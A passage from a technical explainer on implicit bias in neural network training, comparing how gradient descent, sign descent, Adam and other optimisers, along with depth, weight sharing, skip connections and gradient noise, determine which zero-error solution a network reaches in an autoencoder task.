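One possible cause is that the run trained on one item at a time. Weight 1 then gets a gradient at every step, while weights 2 and 3 each get one at about half of the steps. Getting gradients half as often halves their average but divides their root mean square only by √2. So weight 1 moves about √2 times as fast as the others instead of equally fast, and a row that starts at zeros ends near (0.586, 0.414, 0.414).

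The same calculation works for the other rows if training is short compared with the averaging window of s, which is about 1,000 steps at the default β₂. The divisors then stay close to the values set by the starting errors, and the fixed combination above gives the endpoint. The table compares the resulting values of u with those from the other rules.

| Start and row | Delta rule | Sign descent | Adam, one item at a time (calculated) | Adam, reported |
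|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, row 1 | −0.333 | −0.500 | −0.414 | −0.450 |
| Zeros, row 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | about 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ones, row 1 | −0.667 | −0.500 | −0.586 | −0.550 |
| Ones, row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Ones, row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.049 |

The calculated values differ from sign descent in the right rows and in the right direction, though by too much in row 1. The calculation also fits the earlier observation that u₂ and u₃ would have stayed equal, starting from ones, if every step had used both items. But the result depends on the divisors having a long memory. If they followed the current errors instead, row 2 starting from ones would come out at about −0.05, which has the wrong sign.

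A large ε is a less likely cause. It would make Adam behave more like the delta rule, and in a rough calculation that ignores Adam's averages, an ε of about a fifth of the starting error gives the reported row 1. But the same ε would move the first weight of row 2 to about 0.39, and the reported value is 0.4995. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) analyses drift among minima (see the gradient-noise view), but that drift needs noise that persists at the solution, and here there is none. Since the run's settings are unknown, one-item updates remain a guess, which a rerun could easily check.

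### Which distance an optimiser minimises

In the shortcut with the three numbers, the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. The point halfway between the smallest and largest numbers minimises the largest distance to any of them. So the delta rule takes each row to the solution nearest its start in Euclidean distance, while sign descent takes it to a solution that keeps the largest change in any single weight as small as possible.

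Optimisation theory describes both rules as steepest descent, each with its own way of measuring the size of a step. For a loss L and a norm ‖·‖, the step v is the one that minimises

```
⟨∇L(w), v⟩ + ½‖v‖²
```

where ⟨∇L, v⟩ is the first-order change in the loss. With the Euclidean norm, the answer is −∇L, which is gradient descent. With the largest-entry norm (the largest absolute value of any entry, usually written ℓ∞), every weight moves by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. This is sign descent, with a step length proportional to the sum of the absolute gradients, so the steps shrink as the error does.

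In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) examined whether steepest descent under any norm reaches the solution nearest to the start in that norm. They studied linear models with more weights than data points, using losses such as squared error that are smallest at one finite output. They confirmed that it does for gradient descent and for norms based on weighted sums of squares, which covers Adam if its divisors never change.

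They showed that it is false for general norms. Their counterexample uses the ℓ4/3 norm, which lies between the sum of absolute values and the Euclidean norm. In this example, the endpoint depends on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it is not the nearest solution in that norm.

Mirror descent is a family of methods with a reliable rule for which solution training reaches. Each method applies a fixed invertible transformation to the weights, takes the gradient step in the transformed space and transforms back. The transformed weights therefore move only within the span of the data. If training reaches zero error, it ends at the solution closest to the starting weights, as measured by a divergence that depends on the transformation, whatever the step size. Sign descent isn't a form of mirror descent, because the sign function discards the size of the gradient.

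So for squared error, no general theorem shows that Adam finds the solution nearest to its starting weights in the largest-entry norm. Sign descent does so from every start in the three-neuron network, as the shortcut shows. But that result covers only sign descent on this network in the limit of small steps, and the Adam matrices already deviate from it.

### The maximum-margin results

Most theorems about Adam's implicit bias concern classification, where the model has to get the sign of its output right. The usual losses (logistic or exponential) approach zero as the output grows with the correct sign, but never reach it. Once the model classifies every example correctly, the weights keep growing without limit and only their direction settles. Theorists describe this direction by its margin, which is the smallest absolute output over all examples when the weights are scaled to norm 1.

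*Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) summarises the two basic results for linear models. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin under the Euclidean norm. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in 2024 that full-batch Adam, with a suitably decaying learning rate, converges to the direction with the largest margin under the largest-entry norm. For a single example (2, 1, 1) with a positive label, gradient descent's direction is (2, 1, 1) and Adam's is (1, 1, 1), the same two directions in which row 1 first moved from zero.

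Baek and colleagues then showed that the second result depends on the batch size. They proved that when Adam takes one example per step in a fixed order, it converges to the Euclidean answer instead on some datasets. In these datasets, all entries of an example have the same absolute value, as in (1,1,1,1), (2,2,2,−2), (3,3,−3,−3) and (4,−4,4,−4). Each example then adds the same amount to every weight's divisor, so the divisors are equal and no longer distort the gradient. Full-batch Adam adds up the examples' gradients before squaring, so some entries partly cancel and the divisors differ between weights.

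On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with a batch size of one converged to neither the largest-entry margin solution nor the Euclidean one, but ended closer to the latter. Signum, which applies sign descent to an averaged gradient, remains biased towards the largest-entry margin at any batch size if it averages over a long enough period. The common description of Adam as roughly sign descent is therefore most reliable for full batches.

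It is not always safe even there. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, proved that the learning-rate schedule matters too. Let the rate change with time as t^α in a network of L layers (more exactly, one whose output grows by a factor zᴸ when all weights grow by a factor z). They distinguish the following cases:

- If α is below 1/L − 1, so that the rate decays quickly, Adam favours the largest-entry margin.
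- If α lies between 1/L − 1 and 1/L − ½, it still does, provided that the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries.
- If α is above 1/L − ½, there is no fixed norm whose margin Adam maximises in deep linear networks. A constant rate falls into this range for any network with more than two layers.

In the last case, Adam's divisors settle into fixed proportions that depend on the path training took, so each run maximises a Euclidean margin weighted in its own way. On the same two examples, Gronich and Vardi could move the final direction through a continuous range by changing only the starting weights. Gunasekar and colleagues had already found that AdaGrad's final direction depends on the starting weights and the step size. AdaGrad is an older relative of Adam that divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients.

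None of these theorems applies to the three-neuron task. With squared error, every output has to hit a target exactly, so there is no margin to maximise, and the weights stop at a finite point. In the classification results that identify one fixed norm, the weights grow until the start and the early steps no longer affect their direction, whereas in regression the early steps can make up much of the total movement. The proofs also set ε to zero. With endless training, the gradients would eventually fall below any positive ε and Adam would then act like gradient descent, which is how some earlier proofs got a Euclidean margin for Adam. The mechanism still carries over to regression, where batch size and the memory of the divisors also change the direction of Adam's steps, as the calculation for row 1 showed.

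### A rotation test for optimisers

Adam reached the same solution as the delta rule on the second training set because the unseen direction lay along an axis. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, turned this kind of dependence on the axes into a test that applies to networks in which the choice of axes makes no difference to the function.

The test uses one case of factorisation freedom, in which a rotation or reflection Q of the hidden layer changes the weights of a two-layer linear network from W₁ and W₂ to QW₁ and W₂Qᵀ. Singh asked whether two networks trained with the same optimiser, one from the original weights and one from the transformed weights, would compute the same function throughout training.

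The smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Its loss is ½w², where w is the dot product of the two layers' weight vectors. In the first start, both layers have weights (1, 0). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives a second start, with (0.707, 0.707) for both layers, and leaves w at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent reduces w to 0.81 from either start. Adam's first step (with negligible ε) moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by 0.1. This reduces w to 0.9² = 0.81 from the first start but to 2 × 0.607² = 0.737 from the second, because two weights per layer have a nonzero gradient there instead of one.

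Singh proved that an optimiser using only the current gradient matrix G, with one column per hidden neuron, passes the test exactly when its step has the form H(GGᵀ)G. Here H(GGᵀ) can be any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ, which does not change when the hidden layer is rotated. No rule that applies the same nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient can pass. Steepest descent passes if its norm does not change under the rotation.

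Adam's sensitivity to rotation separates it from Muon, a newer optimiser that also evens out its steps. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient to 1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along different perpendicular directions. Muon corresponds to the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value and doesn't change when the matrix is rotated. Adam evens out the individual entries, and rotating a matrix can change its largest entry.

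Singh then trained two-layer linear networks with nine optimisers to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random weighted sums of its entries. Since the matrix has 1,600 entries, infinitely many matrices fit the data. All runs started with weights near zero and reached a training loss below 10⁻⁷. The table gives the average distance from the true matrix, as a fraction of its size, over three random seeds.

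| Optimiser | How it rescales the gradient | Passes the test | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | sets all nonzero singular values to 1 | yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | not at all | yes | 0.131 |
| Scalar-Adam | one divisor shared by all weights | yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | matrices built from past gradients, on both sides | yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | signs of a blend of past and current gradients | no | 0.425 |
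| Signum | signs of the averaged gradient | no | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | a divisor for each weight, no averaged gradient | no | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | a divisor for each weight, from row and column totals | no | 0.543 |
| Adam | a divisor for each weight | no | 0.573 |

The worst single run among the optimisers that pass had an error of 0.313, and the best among those that fail had 0.337. This gap is narrow, and with only 27 runs the separation may be less clean than it looks. Singh also chose each optimiser's learning rate using the same error that the table reports. This hardly mattered for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates.

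Singh reports several exceptions. Muon's error rises to 0.91 at the learning rate that fits the data fastest. Signum fails the test, but it recovers larger matrices almost perfectly when its learning rate decays over 40,000 steps instead of 20,000. Shampoo with a fixed damping constant did worse than Adam at four of five larger matrix sizes in runs with ten seeds. RMSProp was unstable at size 96, where one run failed to fit the data and another reached an error of only 0.144, lower than some runs of gradient descent and the optimisers grouped with it.

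Singh makes clear that passing the test does not guarantee a good solution. One rule of Singh's own design passes it but has an error of 0.61, which is worse than Adam's. To help separate the causes, Singh gave Adam one divisor per row, shared across the hidden neurons, which restores the symmetry but still lets different rows move at different rates. The error fell from 0.570 to 0.461, only about 30 per cent of the way to scalar-Adam's. Most of the difference therefore comes from the unequal rates themselves. Gradient descent from small starting weights fits the strongest directions of the matrix first, and Adam weakens this ordering by giving weak gradients large steps.

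The second experiment kept the data fixed and rotated only the starting weights. Adam's final matrix changed by about a third of its size, while the matrices from gradient descent and scalar-Adam changed by no more than rounding error. Adam's average error barely changed, from 0.544 before rotation to 0.537 after. The hidden axes affect which solution Adam reaches, but on this task they don't make that solution systematically better or worse.

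Slow convergence doesn't explain why Adam's solution differs from gradient descent's either. Singh compared the fitted matrices at equal training loss on four satellite and aerial images with many colour bands. As the learning rate fell, scalar-Adam's matrix kept getting closer to gradient descent's, but Adam's stopped getting closer at a distance 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates. How the size of the starting weights alters these outcomes is part of the question of whether training forgets its start.

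The same symmetry occurs in transformers, the networks behind current language models. The product of an attention head's query and key weight matrices determines how strongly one position in a text draws on another. Rotating both matrices together leaves this product unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The transformers in each pair differed only by such rotations and were trained on the same data in the same order. As a control, other pairs differed by a tiny random perturbation instead.

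After one step of Adam, the functions computed by the rotated pairs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of the control pairs. By the end of training, the rotated pairs' query–key products differed by 56 per cent, although their accuracy on unseen sums was nearly the same. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs computed the same function to within rounding error. Muon's rotated pairs drifted apart later, but so did its control pairs, which suggests numerical instability rather than a dependence on the axes. The rotation test is stronger evidence than the ranking of nine optimisers because its prediction is exact, and a difference after one step is enough to confirm it.

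### Adam and gradient descent in a small nonlinear network

The optimiser can also affect how much a nonlinear network's decision boundary bends. Vasudeva and colleagues studied a classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and fixed output weights of 1 or −1. The data form three round clusters in a plane. In one of their settings, the positive class has clusters centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative class has one at (−0.375, 0). The best boundary bends around the negative cluster.

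With gradient descent in very small steps, all hidden neurons end up pointing along the horizontal axis, so the network uses only x₁ and its boundary is a straight vertical line. With sign descent, the neurons with a positive output weight instead line up with the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), because the gradient has a nonzero entry for each coordinate and the sign function makes the two entries equal. The neurons with a negative output weight alternate between two diagonal steps that cancel vertically, so they point along (−1, 0). For a very wide network, the resulting rule is

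```
gradient descent:   positive if x₁ > 0
sign descent:       positive if 3x₁ + |x₂| > 0
```

Vasudeva and colleagues proved that the bent boundary makes fewer errors when the clusters are far enough apart relative to their width. In a simulation with 100 hidden neurons, Adam itself (β₁ = β₂ = 0.9999) also produced the three directions and the bent boundary.

Their theorems assume unlimited data and a loss that is linear in the output, so unlike in the three-neuron task, the optimisers are not selecting among solutions with zero error. But the cause is the same as in row 1, where sign descent turned a gradient along (2, 1, 1) into a step along (1, 1, 1). The advantage also depends on the coordinate axes. Singh cites a 2025 finding by DePavia and colleagues that rotating the data can reverse Adam's tendency towards the richer boundary.

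## The architecture view: depth, weight sharing and skip connections

So far the network has had one layer with a separate weight for every connection, and the starting weights and the update rule have selected the solution. According to the architecture view, the solution depends more on the number of layers, weight sharing (using the same weights at every position in an image) and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

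In linear networks, weight sharing removes most of the solution family. Extra layers and skip connections do not remove any functions the network can represent, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than the input, but they change which solution training reaches.

### Networks trained on one digit

The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks on a single handwritten 7. They used SGD with momentum and no weight decay, for up to two million steps, and checked that each type of network could represent the identity. They then fed the trained networks other digits, pictures of clothes, geometric patterns and noise.

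| Network | Output for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | noise, mixed with the 7 if the input resembles it |
| Fully connected, many layers | the 7 |
| Convolutional, up to 5 layers | nearly the input itself |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | the edges of the input |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | the 7 |

All these networks reproduced the 7 itself. The pattern was the same with other random seeds, and when the training image was a 3, a 0, or a colour photograph of a dog or an aeroplane.

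Zhang and colleagues proved a special case of the endpoint formula for the one-layer network. The trained network's output is correct along the training image and random in every other direction, where the starting weights still apply.

Extra layers changed this behaviour even in linear networks, which can compute only what a single linear layer can. Depth had more effect than width. A linear network with three hidden layers of 784 neurons behaved less like the one-layer network than a linear network with one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons did, even though it had fewer weights (2.5 million versus 3.2 million).

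When Zhang and colleagues trained only the first layer of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, leaving the second at its random values, the outputs for new images looked like noise. Training both layers made the outputs lean towards the 7.

They also trained networks on all 60,000 digits in the MNIST training set. Even the deepest convolutional networks they tried then learned the identity. The fully connected ones copied new digits well but still failed on other patterns, probably because 60,000 digits don't cover all 784 directions. The corner pixels are dark in every image, for example, so the networks get no training on bright corners.

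### How weight sharing fills in missing directions

In a convolutional layer, each output pixel is a weighted sum of the small patch of input around it, and every patch uses the same set of weights, called a filter. With a 5-by-5 filter on greyscale images, a single layer has 25 weights, and the filter for the identity has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere.

A 28-by-28 image gives 784 equations, one for each output pixel. These equations have to determine 614,656 weights in the fully connected layer but only 25 in the convolutional layer, where each patch of the image is a separate training example for the same filter.

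The effect is easy to see in the three-neuron task. Suppose that the neurons form a row and that each output depends on its own input and the inputs next to it, with shared weights a, b and c and zeros beyond the ends:

```
      b   c   0
W =   a   b   c
      0   a   b
```

The item (1,1,0) then requires b + c = 1, a + b = 1 and a = 0. The only solution is a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, which is the identity. One item now determines the weights, whereas two items left three free numbers in the original network. The starting weights and the choice of optimiser no longer affect the solution, as long as training converges.

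Some of this effect comes from the zeros in the corners of W, which limit each output to nearby inputs. Without weight sharing, these zeros and the two training items together require u₁ = u₃ = 0 but leave u₂ free. Adding sharing forces u₂ to zero as well.

But the content of the item matters. The item (1,0,1) has the patches (0,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,0). The first and third are the same, so this item alone requires only b = 1 and a + c = 0, which leaves one number free.

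Zhang and colleagues proved a general version. For a one-layer convolutional network with m weights, trained on one image with C colour channels, they bounded the mean squared error on new images (ignoring logarithmic factors) by a multiple of

```
m (m/C − r) / C
```

where r is the number of linearly independent patches. For a greyscale image and a 5-by-5 filter, m is 25 and C is 1, so the bound falls to zero when r reaches 25. Padding the image with a blank border doesn't help, because blank patches add nothing to r.

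The theorem covers only one layer, but experiments with deeper networks gave results consistent with it. At a given depth, networks tended more towards the constant output when the training image was smaller, and so had fewer patches, or when the filters were larger. A 29-by-29 filter has 841 weights, more than the number of patches in the image, and five-layer networks with filters of about this size or larger strongly tended to output the 7.

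### Deep convolutional networks

With several convolutional layers, one image no longer determines the solution, and the outcome again depends on how training proceeds. At 20 layers the network returned the 7 whatever the input. Producing a fixed image is difficult for a convolutional network because it applies the same filters at every position and has no direct information about position. Zhang and colleagues looked at the intermediate layers and found that the last few layers grow the 7 inwards from the image's borders, where the padding gives clues about position.

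Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied the same change theoretically. They proved that a one-layer convolutional autoencoder with a single filter learns a full-rank matrix, so it can't project every input onto the training image. In a linear network with 3-by-3 filters, projecting every input onto an arbitrary training image of s by s pixels takes at least s − 1 layers, because the projection generally makes every output pixel depend on every input pixel, and fewer layers can't connect them all.

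Since a 5-by-5 filter reaches two pixels in each direction, the same reasoning gives 14 layers for the networks of Zhang and colleagues, who saw the shift towards the constant output at about 15 layers. The agreement may be a coincidence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also derived a stricter minimum of s⁴/9 layers for linear networks, or about 68,000 for a 28-pixel image. The networks that returned the 7 had far fewer layers and used ReLU, so the linear theory doesn't explain them.

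Another possible explanation is vanishing gradients, where the gradients in the early layers become so small that those layers hardly train. Zhang and colleagues found that the weights in the lower layers moved less in deeper networks. But fully connected ReLU networks already tended towards the constant output with three hidden layers, where the weights in every layer had clearly moved. And the 20-layer convolutional network learned the identity when it was trained on 60,000 images. Weak gradients may contribute, but they don't prevent a network from learning the identity.

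The appendix to the same paper shows that architecture alone doesn't determine which solution a network learns. Shallow convolutional networks leaned towards the identity under all the random initialisations tested, but the common Kaiming initialisation left heavy artefacts in the outputs. The optimisers (SGD, Adagrad, RMSprop, Adam and Adamax) reached different solutions, which gave very different outputs on new images. Since some needed smaller learning rates, Zhang and colleagues also ran SGD at those rates for comparison. The evidence is pictures without summary numbers, so it shows that the optimiser matters but not how much compared with depth.

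### Growth of modes in deep linear networks

Extra layers add no new functions to a linear network, but they do affect how it trains. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out exactly how such networks train when the starting weights keep certain directions, called modes, separate from one another.

For autoassociation, the modes are the eigenvectors of S, the sum of xxᵀ over the training items. Suppose that the first of two layers multiplies the input along one mode by a, and the second multiplies it by b. The network then multiplies it by p = ab, and perfect reproduction requires p = 1. If σ is the eigenvalue of S for this mode, its share of the loss is ½σ(1 − ab)². Gradient descent in very small steps gives

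```
da/dt = σ b (1 − ab)
db/dt = σ a (1 − ab)
```

Each layer's rate of change is proportional to the other layer's weight. It follows that a² − b² stays constant, so layers that start balanced (a = b) remain balanced. The equation for p, compared with that for a single layer, is then

```
one layer:    dp/dt = σ (1 − p)
two layers:   dp/dt = 2σ p (1 − p)
L layers:     dp/dt = Lσ p^(2 − 2/L) (1 − p)
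```

In a two-layer network, a small p grows in proportion to its current size, so it follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 1.

In the three-neuron task, σ is 3 for the sum of the items, 1 for their difference and 0 for the unseen direction n. If both layers start at 0.1 times the identity, p starts at 0.01 in every direction. When the strongest mode is halfway to 1, the weaker one has reached 0.045. In a single layer that also starts at 0.01, the weaker mode would be at 0.21 at that point. Depth therefore makes the network learn the modes more nearly one after another.

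The weaker mode eventually reaches 1 as well, but in the unseen direction σ is zero and p stays at 0.01. The network ends at P + 0.01nnᵀ, almost exactly the projection solution. If the training set contains only one item, S has only one nonzero eigenvalue and only one mode grows. The network then computes approximately

```
W = x̂ x̂ᵀ / ‖x̂‖²
```

where x̂ is the training item. This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the training item. A linear network can't return the same 7 for every input, but it can return the 7 at different brightness. The correlation measure that Zhang and colleagues used for similarity to the constant output ignores such differences in brightness.

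A single layer with very small starting weights would end near the same matrix. Depth makes this happen with larger starting weights too, because the layers' factors multiply. A single layer that starts at half the identity still passes on half of an unseen input after training, while a stack of ten such layers passes on about a thousandth.

Random starting weights don't keep the modes separate, but a similar argument explains why deep linear networks return the 7 instead of noise. An input at right angles to the training image produces some random activity in the first hidden layer, and part of it overlaps with the activity that the training image produces there. The later layers have grown mainly along that pattern, so they turn the overlap into a faint copy of the training image (or its negative). The rest of the activity shrinks at each layer if the starting weights are small enough.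 It doesn't shrink when they are large enough to preserve the length of a typical input, so more noise should remain.

Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear and tanh networks with small random starting weights on 32 orthogonal input patterns. Their curves fit both kinds of network reasonably well, although they warn that the fit for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

### Autoencoders that store their training examples

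Nonlinear networks can go further than projection and turn training examples into attractors. An attractor is a point that the network maps to itself and that nearby inputs converge to when the output is repeatedly fed back in as input. Linear networks have no isolated attractors. The three-neuron network reproduces every weighted sum of the training items exactly, so a slightly altered item within their plane stays altered.

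*Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* describes an autoencoder, ten layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide, that stored 500 small photographs as attractors after Adam had reduced its training error below 10⁻⁸. Repeated passes through the network restored many damaged photographs, even when half of the image was corrupted. Repeated passes starting from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 noise images revealed no attractors besides the training examples.

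The test for an attractor uses the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs. If all its eigenvalues at a reproduced example are below 1 in absolute value, the example is an attractor. For a network with one hidden layer, one training example of length 1 and special rank-one starting weights, the authors derived the largest eigenvalue:

```
φ′(v) v / φ(v)
```

Here φ is the nonlinear function and v is the trained value of the first-layer weights along the example, which is the same for every hidden neuron. For a linear network the expression is exactly 1, so small errors along the example never shrink. With two sigmoid neurons and starting values of 1, it is 0.263, so each pass reduces a small error along the example to about a quarter of its size. Errors at right angles to the example disappear after one pass.

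The paper also proves that, for such networks with the smooth nonlinear functions it uses, infinitely many weight settings reproduce the example without making it an attractor. The architecture makes storage possible, but whether it happens depends on training. Attractors appeared with all five training methods tested, including gradient descent, RMSprop and Adam, whenever the error became small enough. Larger networks stored more examples, and an autoencoder with 31 layers of 512 neurons stored 99 of 100 digits.

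A network can store examples in this way and still copy new inputs well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and (n + 1)d hidden neurons, for n examples in d dimensions, can have an arbitrarily small expected error on new inputs while every training example is an attractor. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, a network trained on digits could look much like the identity after one pass, while repeated passes led to a training digit.

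### Skip connections

A skip connection changes a layer's output from Wx to x + Rx, where R holds the trainable weights. Any square matrix W can be written as I + R, so a linear layer can still compute the same functions. But when its weights are small, the layer now computes something close to the identity (exactly the identity when R is zero), whereas an ordinary layer outputs something close to zero.

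With a skip connection and small random weights R₀, the endpoint formula for the three-neuron network becomes

```
W∞ = P + (I + R₀)(I − P) = I + R₀(I − P)
```

If the entries of R₀ have standard deviation 0.05, W typically starts about 0.09 from the identity, compared with about 1 without the skip connection. The skip connection also makes weight decay pull W towards the identity instead of towards zero, because the decay now shrinks R. Weight decay therefore acts as the penalty on W − I described earlier.

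For a single linear layer, adding a skip connection only changes the starting point. An ordinary layer started at I + R₀ would give the same result with the delta rule or Adam. The architecture matters here because designers usually choose small random starting weights, and with a skip connection the layer then starts near the identity.

In deeper linear networks, a skip connection around each layer has the same effect on every mode. The factor p starts near 1, so the unseen directions pass through almost unchanged and training has little left to correct. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in fully connected ReLU networks. With a skip connection around every two layers, networks trained on the single 7 were strongly biased towards the identity. The outputs became noisier with more layers, probably because each block adds its own random contribution in the unseen directions.

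Hardt and Ma (2018), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, examined how skip connections affect the search for a solution. They studied linear networks of the form

```
f(x) = (I + A_L) ... (I + A₂)(I + A₁) x
```

In an ordinary deep linear network, the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero, even though the error may be large. This is because each layer's gradient contains the product of all the other layers. Hardt and Ma proved that the residual form has no such points as long as every Aᵢ has a largest singular value below 1. Every factor I + Aᵢ is then invertible, so the gradient is zero only at the minimum.

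The proof assumes that the inputs vary in every direction. Its lower bound on the gradient contains the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction, so the bound becomes zero if the data miss a direction. The theorem therefore shows why residual networks can be easier to train on data that cover every direction, but it doesn't explain what they do with unseen directions, which the starting weights still explain better. It also doesn't guarantee that training stays within the region where the result holds.

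### Targets that identity starts cannot learn

Starting at the identity helps when the target is the identity or close to it, but it can prevent a network from learning other targets. In *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018) studied deep linear networks in which every layer starts at the identity matrix I. The inputs x vary equally in all directions, and the targets are Φx for some matrix Φ.

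Gradient descent provably learns Φ efficiently if Φ is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues and the network is deep enough. If Φ is symmetric but has a negative eigenvalue −λ, and the number of layers is even, the loss never falls below λ²/2.

All the layers start equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal. In a two-layer network, each layer multiplies a given eigenvector of Φ by the same number a, so the network multiplies it by a², which can't be negative. If the target is −1, the best available value is a = 0, and gradient descent converges to it.

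One example is the zero-diagonal matrix from the discussion of recommender systems:

```
 0   1   1
 1   0  −1
 1  −1   0
```

This matrix is symmetric, with eigenvalues 1, 1 and −2. Two layers that start at the identity can't learn it from inputs covering all directions. The loss (half the expected squared error) starts at 4.5 and falls only to 2.

Penalising each layer's distance from the identity doesn't help, and gradient descent from the identity can fail even when a solution with layers close to the identity exists. Hardt and Ma proved that such solutions exist for every target with a positive determinant, if the network is deep enough. But Bartlett and colleagues point out that a target with two eigenvalues of −λ and the rest equal to 1 has a positive determinant, and gradient descent from the identity still fails on it.

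Their result assumes that each gradient averages over all possible inputs. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *IDInit* that SGD removes the obstacle because its gradients come from small batches. The first step from the identity changes every layer in the same way, but it generally makes the layers' matrices asymmetric. On the next step, which uses a different batch, the layers' gradients differ. Momentum carries these differences forward and enlarges them. Pan and colleagues calculated the asymmetry for a single layer with random inputs and targets, and in their experiments with deeper networks the layers did become different from one another.

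The mode equations show why a small difference between the two weights is enough. For a target of −λ, the equations are da/dt = b(−λ − ab) and db/dt = a(−λ − ab). Near zero, the difference a − b grows exponentially at rate λ, so the weights eventually take opposite signs and their product can reach the target. But if the difference is tiny, the weights can stay near zero for a long time first.

SGD doesn't always produce this difference. In a network with one neuron per layer and two equal weights, both weights receive the same gradient from every example, so neither small batches nor momentum can make them differ. SGD can do so only when layers have several neurons and examples affect them unevenly.

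Pan and colleagues built an initialisation method on this idea. In each residual block, the last layer starts almost at zero and the earlier one at the identity. If a layer has different numbers of inputs and outputs, they fill the matrix with repeated copies of the identity. They report an average gain of 0.55 per cent over standard random weights on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, and an 11.3 per cent reduction in the computation needed to train the language model BERT-Base. These gains on ordinary training tasks show that starting from the identity can be practical, but they don't show that the trained layers remain near it.

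Even when the identity is the correct target, SGD may not leave a residual network at zero weights. Arditi and colleagues found that noise in the targets can move the layers away from zero while the network as a whole still computes the identity.

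## The gradient-noise view: how SGD chooses among factorisations of the identity

In the three-neuron task, training stops once the network reproduces both items. With noisy targets, even a network with the lowest possible expected error can be wrong on nearly every example, so each new batch still changes the weights. According to the gradient-noise view, these changes do not cancel out, and over many steps they move the weights from one solution to another.

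Arditi and colleagues tested this with the two-layer residual network from the first section. Its targets are y = x + ε, where ε is independent noise with mean zero. Including their skip connections, the two layers are M₁ = I + W₁ and M₂ = I + W₂. Every solution has M₂ = M₁⁻¹, and the zero-weight solution is M₁ = M₂ = I.

### One number per layer

In the smallest version, x and ε are single numbers with variance 1, and the layers multiply by a and b. The expected loss is (ab − 1)² + 1, which equals 1 everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

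Let r = y − abx be the error on one example. With step size α, SGD changes the two numbers like this:

```
a ← a + δb,     b ← b + δa,     where δ = 2αrx
```

Squaring both and subtracting gives an exact rule for the imbalance between the layers:

```
a² − b²  ←  (1 − δ²)(a² − b²)
```

For infinitely small steps, δ² is negligible and a² − b² stays constant, as in the deep linear networks of the previous section. With finite steps, this imbalance shrinks a little whenever the error is not zero. On the curve ab = 1, the error is the noise and δ² averages 4α², so the imbalance keeps shrinking until a² = b², which here means a = b = 1 or a = b = −1.

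Arditi and colleagues saw this in runs with α = 0.01 and one example per step. The weights moved quickly to the curve, then drifted slowly along it to one of the two points, depending on where they started. At this step size, the imbalance halves about every 1,700 steps, while the distance from the curve halves about every 17 steps near a = b = 1.

The size of the gradients points to the same two places. On the curve, the derivatives of the loss on one example are −2εbx and −2εax, so the expected squared length of the gradient is

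```
4(a² + b²) = 4(a² + 1/a²)
```

This is lowest, at 8, when a is 1 or −1, and is 17 when a is 2. SGD has drifted to the solutions where its gradients fluctuate least, and this description also applies to larger networks.

### Deriving the added loss term

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. As the weights θ move, the gradient g changes too, at a rate given by the matrix of second derivatives H (the Hessian). After a time α, gradient flow has reached

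```
θ − αg + ½α²Hg
```

up to smaller terms, whereas one ordinary step of size α goes to θ − αg. The two can be made to agree by running the flow on a slightly different loss. The gradient of ¼‖g‖² is ½Hg, so adding (α/4)‖g‖² to the loss cancels the extra term.

SGD takes each step on the loss of a random batch, so the same correction applies batch by batch. Averaging it over batches of K independent examples gives

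```
S = (α/4) × expected ‖batch gradient‖²
  = (α/4) × ( ‖average gradient‖² + variance of one example's gradient / K )
```

*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) calls the original loss plus S the entropic loss, by analogy with forces in physics that come from random motion. At a solution the average gradient is zero and only the second part of S remains. Full-batch gradient descent lacks this second part, so it stops at the first solution it reaches. For the one-number network, gradient flow on S shrinks a² − b² at the average rate found above, 4α² per step.

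S is small because it is proportional to the step size. While the error is still falling, the original loss has much more effect on the weights than S. But the original loss is constant along a family of solutions, so S determines the direction of movement there.

### Equal noise and orthogonal layers

With d inputs of variance 1 and noise whose variance averages 1 per output, the term becomes

```
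S = (αd/K) × ( ‖M₁‖² + expected ‖M₂ᵀε‖² )
```

The first part comes from the second layer's gradient, which is proportional to the activity from the first layer. The second part comes from the first layer's gradient, which is proportional to the noise passed back through the second layer.

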